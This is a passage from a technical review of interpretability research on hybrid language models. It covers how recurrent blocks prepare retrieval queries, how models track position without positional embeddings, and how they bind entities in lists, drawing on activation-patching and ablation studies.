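Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) asked in *Who Asks, Who Answers* what the recurrent layers were preparing. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight entries, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", then a question about one key and the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the correct next token is "wood". All keys and values are single tokens, and the models get at least 99% of the prompts right.

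Zeng and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen3.5-9B, whose 32 layers include eight recurrent blocks of three layers each, numbered $G_0$ to $G_7$, with a softmax layer after each block. They first cut the network off after each layer in turn and read an answer from what remained. Up to layer 18, the cut model did no better than guessing among the eight values. Adding layer 19, a softmax layer, raised its score from 0 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model. Knowledge, by contrast, improved gradually with depth. They call layer 19 the *reader*.

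So far this agrees with the older account. But cutting a network after layer 19 leaves all the recurrent layers below it in place, including $G_4$ (layers 16 to 18).

### The first recurrent block

Zeng and colleagues next removed one block at a time by setting the output of its recurrent layers to zero, leaving the feed-forward and softmax layers in place. Accuracy was 1% without $G_0$ and 5% without only the very first layer.

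Zeng and colleagues replaced the whole of $G_0$, which they call the *Encode* block, with one linear map fitted to its inputs and outputs and applied to each token separately. Accuracy returned to 100%. Such a map cannot move information between tokens, so $G_0$ does not have to join each key to its value for retrieval to work on this task. Later layers apparently just need each token's vector in the form that $G_0$ normally gives it.

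The block does more than this for ordinary text. With the linear map in place, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 10.6 to 44.7. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) saw a similar dependence on the first layer in the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, reported in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. They removed six randomly chosen layers in each of five trials. Perplexity was about 204,000 in the one trial that removed layer 0 and averaged 350 in the others.

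### Redirecting the answer from one block

Zeng and colleagues used activation patching to find out which block selects the entry. They used two prompts with the same dictionary. The query is "banana" in the donor prompt and "ginger" in the host prompt. They ran the host prompt but replaced one block's recurrent output at the final token with the donor's.

Replacing $G_4$'s output at the final token made the model give banana's value in 99% of cases, although the prompt asked about ginger. With two other ways of writing the prompt, it did so in 97% and 98% of cases. Layer 19's attention also moved to banana's entry. Replacing any other block's output at the final token never changed the answer, and neither did replacing $G_4$'s output at the dictionary entries. The paper calls $G_4$ the *Address* block.

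$G_4$ could influence the reader's choice through the query at the final token or through the key vectors of the entries. Zeng and colleagues computed the queries with and without $G_4$, did the same for the key vectors, and mixed them. They measured how selective the reader was by comparing its attention to the right entry with its attention to the other seven:

$$\text{selectivity} = \log a_{\text{right}} - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \ne \text{right}} \log a_j$$

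The intact model scored 5.45. Replacing its key vectors with those from the run without $G_4$ lowered the score to 4.80, and the right entry still always received the most attention. Replacing the query instead lowered the score to 1.36, and the right entry received the most attention only about half the time. The block therefore works mainly on the query. Older accounts cover how a head reads an entry but mostly leave out how its query is formed.

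The name of the requested key reaches the final token through the block's recurrent state. The researchers ran a donor prompt and a host prompt through the second-last token, copied the donor's state in the three $G_4$ layers to the host, and let the host process its own last token. The answer switched to the donor's in 99% of cases. Replacing the host's last-token input to $G_4$ with the donor's, without copying the state, had no effect. In all these prompts, the key appears only a few tokens before the end, so the experiment doesn't test whether the state can hold the key's name over a long stretch of text.

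$G_4$ writes its result just before a softmax layer. Su and colleagues found the few very large activations that hybrids depend on just before softmax layers too, but Zeng and colleagues did not examine whether $G_4$'s result is related to these activations.

### Why removing the same block changes so little

If $G_4$ tells the reader what to look up, removing it should be disastrous. Accuracy stayed at 100%.

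Removing the block did break the reader, whose attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. But two later softmax layers in Qwen3.5-9B, layers 23 and 27, found the entry instead. The recurrent blocks after layer 19 carry a weaker signal about which key the question named, and this signal is enough for the later readers when no other signal competes with it. In the intact model, $G_4$'s signal is stronger and all three readers follow it, so replacing the block's output can redirect the answer even though the model can find the entry without the block.

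Accuracy doesn't reflect the damage because it measures only whether the right word ranks first. The right value's lead over an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6, which is still a large lead. The same removal cut accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0% in the hybrid Granite 4.0 1B, which have less backup.

In Qwen3.5-9B, patching between matched prompts suggests that $G_4$ is central to retrieval and $G_0$ is not. Ablation alone would have misled a researcher about both, because accuracy falls sharply when $G_0$ is removed but barely changes when $G_4$ is.

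Ablating whole groups of layers is even harder to interpret. When Borobia and colleagues removed all six softmax layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, its average benchmark score was 0.210, compared with 0.206 when they removed six random layers. Perplexity rose 82-fold without the softmax layers and about 35,200-fold without the recurrent ones. But that comparison is very uneven, because the model has 18 recurrent layers and only six softmax layers, and removing a layer also removed its feed-forward part.

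### Moving the block to a different architecture

Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet and Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2, and different companies trained them separately. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the Address block from one model family would work in the other.

The models represent the same text with different vectors, so a block from one cannot use the other's residual stream directly. The researchers left both models' weights unchanged and ran the models on matching inputs. They then used ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients, to fit linear maps between the two sets of activations. One map translates the receiving model's vectors for the borrowed block, and another translates the block's output back.

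Because a fitted map might solve the task by itself, one control replaces the block with only a linear map for each token. Another inserts the borrowed block with its recurrent output set to zero but leaves its feed-forward layers and both maps working. The table gives the receiver's accuracy in per cent.

| Block taken from → placed in | No block | Linear map only | Borrowed block, recurrence off | Borrowed block |
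|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 4.0 1B | 1 | 24 | 28 | 92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 4.0 7B | 0 | 14 | 18 | 94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 30 | 21 | 46 |

In the first three rows, the result clearly depends on the recurrent computation. The last row is a partial failure. Granite 4.0 7B has two readers, at layers 25 and 35, each with its own Address block, and the researchers had to run these blocks one after the other without the softmax layer that normally separates them. They also cut Qwen3.5-9B off after layer 19 so that later readers couldn't restore its performance, and with that cutoff it could reach at most 75%.

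This is unusually direct evidence that an algorithm can survive a change of architecture, because a block from one model can replace the other's on this task. The test used only the dictionary prompts, so the claim is limited to them. A borrowed block that can point to "mango" may be useless for the original block's other functions.

### Larger models use several blocks

In the four Qwen3.5 models up to 9B, one Address block guides all three main readers, because the first reader influences the ones after it. In the 27B model, no single block can redirect the answer. Blocks $G_8$ to $G_{10}$ guide the readers at layers 39 and 43, and $G_{11}$ and $G_{12}$ guide those at layers 51 and 59. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted all five blocks together, 98% of answers followed the donor.

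Removing all five left the 27B model's accuracy at 100%, so the weaker signals elsewhere were again sufficient. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, fell to 34% without its three Address blocks, so size alone does not guarantee this robustness. Its answers also followed the donor less often, in 75% of cases.

A test that finds the mechanism in a small model can miss it in a large one. The single-block patch that works at 9B would suggest that the 27B model has no Address block. Kimi K3, with 24 softmax layers, could well need an even larger joint patch, but none of these studies tested it.

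### When the model has to work out what to look up

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studies questions that, unlike the dictionary question, do not name their key. For example, a prompt might say that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and then ask where the ball is. The model has to find "Alice" before it can find "garden".

They patched the residual stream at the final token from one story to another. In the donor story, Alice is in the office, on line 14 of the list. In the receiving story, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen on line 14, and Carol is in the hall. The model's new answer then indicates what the transplanted vector contained:

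- "Office" means it already held the donor's answer.
- "Garden" means it held the key "Alice", which the receiving model then looked up in its own story.
- "Kitchen" means it held a position in the list.

Nothing predicts "hall", so it serves as a baseline. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in a word's score after the patch, the effect of the key is $\Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$, and the effect of a finished answer is $\Delta\ell(\text{office}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$.

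Kale and colleagues made this patch before every layer of twelve models. In each model, the key effect rose to a peak and then fell across a layer with attention, while the answer effect jumped. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, the switch came mainly at layer 40, its last attention layer. Attention accounted for 95% of the rise in the answer effect, although only four of the model's 28 token-mixing layers use it. Changes in eight heads at layer 40 reproduced nearly all of the key effect.

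The recurrent layers carried the key up to that point. When the researchers replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers in a story about Alice with those from a story about Bob, the lookup moved partly from Alice's place to Bob's in all four hybrids they tested. A control weakens this result somewhat, because swapping recurrent layers that had seemed unimportant also created some lookup of Bob's place, and in Nemotron-H almost as much as swapping the selected layers did. Only swapping the layers selected for their importance removed the lookup of Alice's place. The evidence that these layers are needed is therefore stronger than the evidence that they alone carry the key.

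Kale and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues used different methods and mostly different models, but both concluded that recurrent layers supply the thing to look up and softmax heads find it. The transplanted vectors also held a weaker pointer to the line number, which bears on whether models find items by position or by content.

### What remains when one memory is missing

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) divided the model by type of memory instead of by layer. They ran a hybrid on a context, such as a dictionary, then deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state before the model read the question. They also instructed it to answer only in a certain language. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of their nine models.

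| Model | Task | Both memories | Recurrent state only | KV cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | dictionary | 100 | 0 | 89 |
| | answer language | 97 | 70 | 1 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | dictionary | 99 | 0 | 94 |
| | answer language | 94 | 77 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | dictionary | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| | answer language | 96 | 41 | 25 |

Only the KV cache preserves the dictionary, while the recurrent state carries most of the effect of the language instruction, although this split is less clear in Falcon-H1-34B. With only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the language it had been told to use but did not use it.

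Deleting a memory creates a condition that did not occur in the model's training, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In every case, Qwen3.5-4B's output used the dictionary value from the first context and the language from the second. Both memories were intact, so the result is much harder to attribute to damage.

The recurrent state also kept the theme of a list, but not a dependable record of its items. After a list including "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its recurrent state wrongly accepted "sleep" as a list word 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words.

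Zeng and colleagues found the retrieval target in the recurrent state, yet retrieval still mostly worked when Afendulev and colleagues deleted that state. The two experiments intervened at different times. Afendulev and colleagues deleted the state before the question, so the recurrent layers could form a new target when they read the question. Zeng and colleagues copied the state after the question. Both results fit an account in which the KV cache holds the dictionary and the recurrent state holds the name of the entry to find.

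The conflict with Kale and colleagues is harder to resolve. Afendulev and colleagues found essentially no retrieval by recurrent layers alone, but Kale and colleagues found that these layers can sometimes retrieve a stored fact themselves. They changed the memories of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer to put Alice in the kitchen instead of the garden. This raised the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" in four of seven hybrids, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and by less in the other three. A further test in two of the models showed that the answer followed the person's name, not the line number.

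Part of the explanation is probably that the effect is small. Under normal conditions it shifted the odds without changing the model's first choice, and Afendulev and colleagues counted only correct first choices. It also appeared with place names but not with numbers. The two experiments had no models in common, and three of Kale's seven hybrids showed no effect. Even so, the claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval is too strong, because it is false for at least some models.

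Anyone repeating these tests should also check for a software fault that Afendulev and colleagues describe. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only if the next input is a single token. If they receive the whole question at once, they ignore the state without an error message, so a test of "recurrent state only" actually tests the model with no context. In one model, restoring the state did not change the output scores until the researchers fed in the question token by token.

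### From dictionaries to real questions

A dictionary prompt is a favourable case for a clean division of work, because each answer is a single token, appears verbatim in the text, and depends on one entry. Zeng and colleagues chose it because matched prompts that differ only in the key make patching possible. Their experiments end at the first token, so they do not cover whole-sentence answers, where the model has to keep its target while it writes and also move through the retrieved passage.

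In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) made cuts like those of Afendulev and colleagues, but tested them on ordinary reading questions about texts averaging 84,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% correctly. It answered 20.2% correctly when only attention could carry information from the text to the question, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. Some of that 5.1% may be questions a model can guess without the text. Attention is again the more important route, but on its own it preserves only two thirds of the performance, compared with 89% for the same model on dictionaries.

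Attention alone kept 63% of the full model's accuracy when the answer to a question appeared word for word in the text, and 46% when it did not. It kept 60% when one piece of evidence was enough and 50% when the model had to combine several. Experiments with dictionaries therefore probably understate what the recurrent memory contributes.

The division also depends on training. Ordinary fine-tuning on such questions raised the attention-only score to 25.0% and left the recurrent-only score at 5.0%. Lee and colleagues then added a training exercise in which attention could not reach the earlier text. This made the recurrent route more useful and raised overall accuracy by 3.9 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. However, *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) links fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning to a loss of long-range recall.

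The known mechanisms may not explain all retrieval in hybrid models, even on artificial tasks. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), nearly half the predictions of RecurrentGemma 2B and a small Granite hybrid matched none of the three retrieval mechanisms researchers had described in transformers.

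## How models track position without positional embeddings

Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra have no positional embeddings in any layer, so their attention layers must get information about word order another way. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, with three kinds of evidence. A construction proves that some choice of weights would let a model compute position, but training may never produce those weights. Experiments on trained models can show what training does produce. Probes are small networks trained to predict a token's position from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain positional information, but the model may not use it.

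### Counting with the causal mask

The causal mask, which hides later tokens from each token, is enough to reveal position. Suppose a head attends evenly to every token it can reach, and its value is 1 for the first token and 0 for all others. Its output at token $t$ is

$$o_t = \frac{1 + 0 + \dots + 0}{t} = \frac{1}{t}$$

The head outputs $1/t$ at token $t$, which is 0.25 at the fourth token and 0.2 at the fifth, and the feed-forward network that follows can convert $1/t$ into $t$. In a bidirectional encoder, where every token attends to the whole text, the same head would output 0.1 at every position of a ten-token text.

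To count this way, the head has to distinguish the first token from the rest, which is easy if every text begins with a special start token. But Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues proved in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) that if a text consists of one token repeated, a NoPE transformer gives the same output at every position. Counting also becomes less precise in longer texts, because the signal changes less with each token. It falls by 20% from the fourth token to the fifth, but by only 0.1% from the thousandth to the next. A single number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, can't reliably represent a change that small.

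Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that the first layer of a NoPE transformer can recover every token's absolute position if the text begins with a start token. They also proved that later layers can use this for relative position. As long as nothing overwrites the stored positions, the attention score between tokens $n$ and $m$ can take the form

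$$q_n \cdot k_m = f_{\text{content}}(q, k) + f_{\text{distance}}(n - m)$$

Distance can then influence attention much as it does with an explicit encoding. Both theorems are proved by construction. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) see a practical limitation in the first proof because it relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees only that some large enough network can compute the required function.

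### Early evidence from probes

Earlier evidence suggested that trained models recover position. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter transformers with and without positional encodings. Perplexity was 13.10 without any encoding and 13.05 with learned position embeddings. ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, did best at 12.51.

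They then trained a separate probe on each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. In the model without positional encoding, accuracy started at chance but was clearly above it within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as high as in the model with learned position embeddings. Accuracy was highest near the start of the text and lower further on, which fits the $1/t$ account.

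To test whether the model needs this information, Haviv and colleagues picked a random token and shuffled all the tokens before it. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model depends on word order. The test doesn't show that the model uses the absolute positions the probe found, because shuffling also changes which words are adjacent, and that would hurt a model that tracked only relative distance.

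A bidirectional encoder, which has no causal mask, had a perplexity of 147.18 when trained without positional encoding and about 4 when trained with it. This is strong evidence that causal models without positional encoding get their positional information from the mask, but it doesn't show how they extract it.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained models with about 107 million parameters. The patterns in models without positional embeddings (NoPE) were most like those in models with T5's relative bias, a learned adjustment to the attention score for each distance, and least like those in models with absolute embeddings or RoPE. Training may therefore favour relative distance even though absolute position is available. This evidence is only suggestive because the comparison used the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so one matching pair could make two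 very different layers look alike.

### Similarity between neighbouring tokens

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed that the positional signal lies in how similar tokens' vectors are to each other. Two neighbouring tokens attend to almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their attention outputs point in similar directions. Suppose attention is even and the values are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine similarity between the outputs at tokens $m$ and $n$, with $m < n$, is then

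$$\cos(o_m, o_n) = \sqrt{m/n}$$

This gives 0.89 for the fourth and fifth tokens and 0.71 for the fourth and eighth.

In the $1/t$ account, one vector is enough to determine a token's position, but the model needs a head that singles out the first token. The similarity account requires no special token or training, but the positional signal appears only when two vectors are compared. Attention already makes such comparisons, since each score is a product of a query and a key.

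Zuo and colleagues measured how often a token was more similar to the nearer of two earlier tokens, where 0.5 is chance. In untrained six-layer models, this score rose from about 0.5 at the token embeddings to at least 0.97 after one layer. In models trained on four tasks that depend on order, such as reversing a string of digits, the score peaked at 0.96–0.99 in the early layers and fell to 0.76–0.85 in the last. The pattern did not appear with bidirectional attention.

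Probes predicted a token's position from one of three inputs: the token's full vector, the variance of that vector's entries, or its similarity to the last token's vector. Variance had been proposed earlier as a position signal because averaging over more tokens tends to shrink it. Similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer, in both untrained and trained models. The full vector gave the worst predictions in untrained models, so these models had no fixed code for each position.

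Every text in the probe experiment was 32 tokens long, so a token's distance from the end also determines its absolute position, and the probe results can't separate the two. Neither similarity nor variance predicted position perfectly, although the models could solve the tasks perfectly. Zuo and colleagues accept that these two signals probably don't explain everything.

A more serious problem is that in long texts the signal almost disappears over ordinary distances. For example, the formula gives a similarity of 0.995 between tokens 1,000 and 1,010. A model that reads a million tokens therefore needs a better way to track position.

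### Distance from decay and from sliding windows

A recurrent layer has a signal that doesn't depend on the length of the text. If its forgetting factor is 0.9, each new token leaves 90% of every stored association. After five tokens, $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ remains, and after twenty, about 0.12. These figures are the same at token 100 and token 100,000, because decay depends on the distance back from the current token, whereas $1/t$ depends on the distance from the start.

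With a single decay factor, the signal is ambiguous because 0.59 could also come from a weaker association that the layer has only just stored. A second channel with a factor of 0.99 would resolve this. It retains 0.95 after five tokens, so if both channels start at the same strength, the ratio between them is 0.62 whatever that strength is. KDA has a separate factor for each channel, so it could represent distance this way. But its factors also depend on the text, so five tokens in one passage may cause as much decay as fifty in another.

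Sliding-window attention provides a similar signal, as Dawes, Alonso and colleagues showed in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026). If a layer averages evenly over the last $w$ tokens, the similarity between two outputs $d$ tokens apart is roughly the share of tokens their windows have in common:

$$c(d) \approx \max(0,\ 1 - d/w)$$

When each output is computed from a window of 64 tokens, neighbouring outputs share 63 of those tokens and outputs 64 positions apart share none, however long the text is. Later layers with global NoPE attention can then attend more to nearby tokens by attending more to similar ones.

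In models of up to 350 million parameters that alternate sliding-window layers with global NoPE layers, nearby tokens had similar vectors even before training. At that stage, the NoPE layers hardly attended more to nearby tokens than to distant ones, because random query and key matrices don't detect the similarity. Early in training, the matrices adjusted and the NoPE layers began to give nearby tokens higher attention scores.

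Smaller windows gave a stronger signal and a lower loss. When the sliding-window layers also lacked RoPE, both the preference for nearby tokens and the model's performance collapsed with large windows. This is the best evidence that the models depend on the signal, although changing the window also affects what else a layer can do. A more direct test would remove the shared component from a trained model's keys and measure which abilities the model loses.

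Dawes and colleagues report the same effect in small hybrids that combine NoPE attention with KDA, as Kimi K3 does. This gives some experimental support to the suggestion that KDA's decay works as a positional encoding, though the short convolutions in KDA layers may also contribute.

In a 2025 study by Krishna Puvvada and colleagues, probes could predict absolute position in transformers with only global NoPE attention, but not in hybrids with sliding windows. The hybrids still appear to track position, but as relative distance, which a probe for absolute position isn't designed to find. Someone relying on that probe might wrongly conclude that the hybrids don't track position.

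### What RoPE does in a trained model

Models with RoPE contain attention heads that always attend to a fixed relative position, whatever the words are. These heads are among the clearest positional features in a transformer, and they depend on RoPE's rotation of coordinate pairs. In Google's Gemma 7B, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

Barbero and colleagues measured the length of each pair in Gemma's queries and keys, which limits how much the pair can contribute to an attention score. The slow pairs were much longer on average in every layer. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for using the fast pairs. One always attended to the current token and the other to the token before it.

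Such a previous-token head can give every token the same key and use a query equal to that key rotated by one step. For the fastest pair, the contribution of a token $d$ places back is proportional to $\cos(d - 1)$, which is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. For the slowest pair, all three values are almost exactly 1, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The fastest pair's value returns to 0.96 at seven tokens back, so a precise head needs several pairs with different speeds.

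The slow pairs seem to handle matching by content, since a match gets nearly the same score at any moderate distance. But over a long enough text, these pairs also rotate out of alignment. Barbero and colleagues therefore trained versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma in which some pairs did not rotate at all. The table gives the models' perplexity on the Wiki dataset (lower is better).

| Pairs that rotate | Perplexity |
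|---|---|
| All | 4.463 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 |
| None | 4.859 |

The first three results are too close together to support strong conclusions. But rotating only the fastest quarter of the pairs gives 83% of full RoPE's improvement over no rotation, so most of the benefit doesn't require slow rotation. Removing the fastest quarter does little harm, perhaps because the next-fastest pairs can serve the same purpose.

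### Previous-token heads and induction without RoPE

Barbero and colleagues also proved that a NoPE head cannot reliably form a current-token or previous-token pattern. Their proof considers a token that occurs twice. If its vectors contain no positional information, both occurrences have the same key, so the head has to give them equal weight. This rules out a reliable previous-token head in the first layer, but a later layer can still have one if earlier layers have made the two occurrences different.

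Models also develop these heads more slowly under NoPE than under RoPE, according to Gelberg and colleagues. They found that, at the start of training, the gradients pushing heads towards the current or previous token were far smaller under NoPE, and the gap widened in deeper layers. All token vectors are close together at that stage, so a NoPE head attends almost evenly and its outputs are close together too. Even at that stage, RoPE makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens.

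This can be consistent with the clear positional pattern that Zuo and colleagues found in untrained models, because their score records only which of two tokens is more similar, however small the difference, and an untrained head doesn't yet turn that difference into attention. Gelberg's gradients apply only to the start of training, so they don't show when the heads appear. But the NoPE model had a higher loss throughout training, as expected from slower growth.

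The standard induction circuit needs a previous-token head in its first layer, with the induction head in a later one. Without positional encoding, a transformer can still perform induction with three layers, as Wang and Sato proved in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2025). Their construction works as follows:

1. The first layer computes each token's position and writes it to the residual stream, as in Kazemnejad's first theorem.
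2. The second layer contains the previous-token head. Every query is 1 and the key at position $i$ is $C \cdot i$, where $C$ is a large constant, so later tokens get higher scores. The head cannot attend to the current token, so the previous token gets the highest score. With $C = 5$, it receives about 99.3% of the weight.
3. The third layer contains an ordinary induction head.

A model without positional embeddings needs the extra layer because it has to compute position before a head can use it. RoPE supplies relative position inside the first attention layer, so two layers are enough.

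The construction assumes a start token and a mask that excludes the current token. Standard attention includes the current token, which would get the highest score. Having the first layer also write the square of each position would fix this, because the second layer could then use the score $2(t-1)i - i^2$, which is highest at the previous position, $i = t - 1$.

This helps explain why the two-layer attention model that Arora and colleagues tested fell to 5.62% on associative recall without position embeddings. Its first layer could not contain a reliable previous-token head, and putting that head in the second layer would leave no later layer for the lookup. Wang and Sato chose their weights by hand, so their proof doesn't show that training would find them. Training a three-layer model on the same task would help show whether it does. In a hybrid model, a short convolution may make the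 extra layer unnecessary.

*Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) gives an even more general construction, proving that sliding-window transformers without positional encoding are Turing complete. In principle, one layer with one head is enough to carry out any computation. The proof allows the window to grow during the computation, so it is far from describing a trained language model.

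### Removing RoPE from a trained model

If RoPE mainly helps positional heads form, a model might not need it once those heads exist. Gelberg and colleagues tested this with a method they call DroPE. They trained a model with RoPE, removed the rotation from every layer, and then trained the model a little longer on texts of the original length.

In the first experiment, a model with about half a billion parameters trained on 14 billion tokens with RoPE, then 2 billion without it. It matched the perplexity of a model that had RoPE for all 16 billion tokens, and did better than one that never had it. The table gives the percentage of successful retrievals when items were hidden in texts twice as long as those used in training.

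| Model | Several keys requested | One key requested | All values of one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE, rescaled with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| NoPE from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| RoPE, then removed | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

YaRN, a common method for extending a RoPE model to longer texts, slows the slowest rotations so that their angles stay within the range seen in training. Gelberg and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-0.5B, YaRN barely changed the attention of a positional head but shifted the attention of a head that matched content. This fits Barbero's account, in which the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions match content.

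DroPE also works on existing models. SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, regained over 95% of its benchmark performance after fewer than 5 billion tokens of further training without RoPE. A version trained for longer without RoPE found a hidden sentence in long texts 74.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% with YaRN. This experiment also normalised the queries and keys, so removing RoPE may not account for the whole gain. Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks after 20 billion tokens of retraining without RoPE, compared with 21.9 for the best rescaling method.

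These results show that the behaviour survives the removal of RoPE, but they don't show how. Without rotation, an idealised previous-token head that gives every token the same key would attend evenly to the whole prefix, because nothing would distinguish one token from another. The $1/t$ account requires this kind of averaging. Retraining might therefore turn former positional heads into counters and build new previous-token heads in later layers, or it might do something else. Following the same heads across a few retraining checkpoints would help settle this.

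### Looking for positional features in a hybrid

Barbero's method identifies positional heads by their use of fast-rotating pairs, so it can't be applied to Kimi K3, where no pairs rotate. A probe for absolute position might also fail, as it did in the sliding-window hybrids. Dawes and colleagues' method is more promising. They average a head's attention scores at each distance over many texts, so that the effects of particular words largely cancel out and any preference for certain distances remains. This works in any layer that computes softmax scores, including K3's 24 global layers, but not directly in its KDA layers.

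An average preference for recent tokens is much less specific than a head that always selects the previous token, so finding this preference in K3 would not show that the model has previous-token heads. Patching would still be needed to test whether the model uses the signal. A model can also label the items in a list by their order, which is a separate signal from token distance.

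## Finding the right item by place or by content

Suppose a prompt describes what is in each of twenty boxes and then asks which box holds the coin. The model has to keep each object linked to its box, which researchers call entity binding. As in the earlier example of Anna's key, it could find the right box by place (the third one in the list) or by content (the one linked to "coin"). Retrieval by place needs a record of the order of the items, so a change in positional encoding could affect it more than retrieval by content.

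The objects in this task stay in their boxes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) treats binding as a prerequisite for the harder problem of tracking objects that move.

### Three ways to find the box

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three retrieval mechanisms by what the model holds at the end of the question:

- In the *positional* mechanism it holds a place in the list, such as "third", and returns the box at that place.
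- In the *lexical* mechanism it holds the name in the question, "coin", and returns the box that goes with it.
- In the *reflexive* mechanism it holds a pointer to the answer itself, such as box D, and follows the pointer back to that token.

Causal attention makes the reflexive mechanism necessary for some questions. In "the coin is in box D", information can pass from "coin" to "D" but not backwards, so the model can't mark "coin" with "D" and later find it by searching for that mark. The model stores a pointer to "coin" at the token "D" as it reads the list. When asked "What is in box D?", it retrieves the pointer from "D" and follows it to "coin".

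Activation patching can separate the three mechanisms if the prompts are arranged so that each one leads to a different box. This pair follows Gur-Arieh and colleagues' design:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Object in question | Correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving | cup in D | coin in F | ring in M | comb in T | comb | T |
| Donor | cup in M | ring in F | coin in D | comb in T | coin | D |

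The patch copies the residual stream at the final token, just before the model retrieves the answer, from the donor prompt to the receiving one. The model then answers M if the copied vector holds "third", F if it holds "coin", and D if it holds a pointer to D. If the model answers T, the patch had no effect.

D is ambiguous because it is also the donor prompt's finished answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with a donor answer that did not occur in the receiving prompt. The model would still give that answer if the vector held the answer itself, but not if it held a pointer, which would have no target in the receiving prompt. Gemma 2 2B did not give the absent answer at the layer they had chosen, though it did one layer later, so the vector at the chosen layer held a pointer.

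### Position blurs in the middle of a list

Earlier studies had explained binding by position alone, mostly using two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 items on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of a 20-item list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from items close to the patched position, as if the model represented that position only approximately.

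They described this with a formula for the score of each item $i$:

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive terms each favour a single item, while the positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place. On one task, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is below the 0.50 scored by treating all items as equally likely.

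The positional signal becomes even less precise in long texts. When the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler, it almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first item. The lexical mechanism also weakened.

### Ordering labels

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how retrieval by place works. As the model reads, it gives each item an ordering label, such as "first" or "second", and stores the label with the item. When the model is asked a question, it forms a copy of the right label at the final token. In a step the researchers call a lookback, attention matches this copy to the stored label and retrieves the item.

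In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. In the donor story, the right answer is tea, which comes first. When the researchers patched the final token's activation from the donor story into the other story, at any layer between 34 and 52 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The patch carried the label "first", and the model applied it to the drinks in its own story. Patches after layer 56 produced "tea", so by then the model had already used the label to retrieve the drink.

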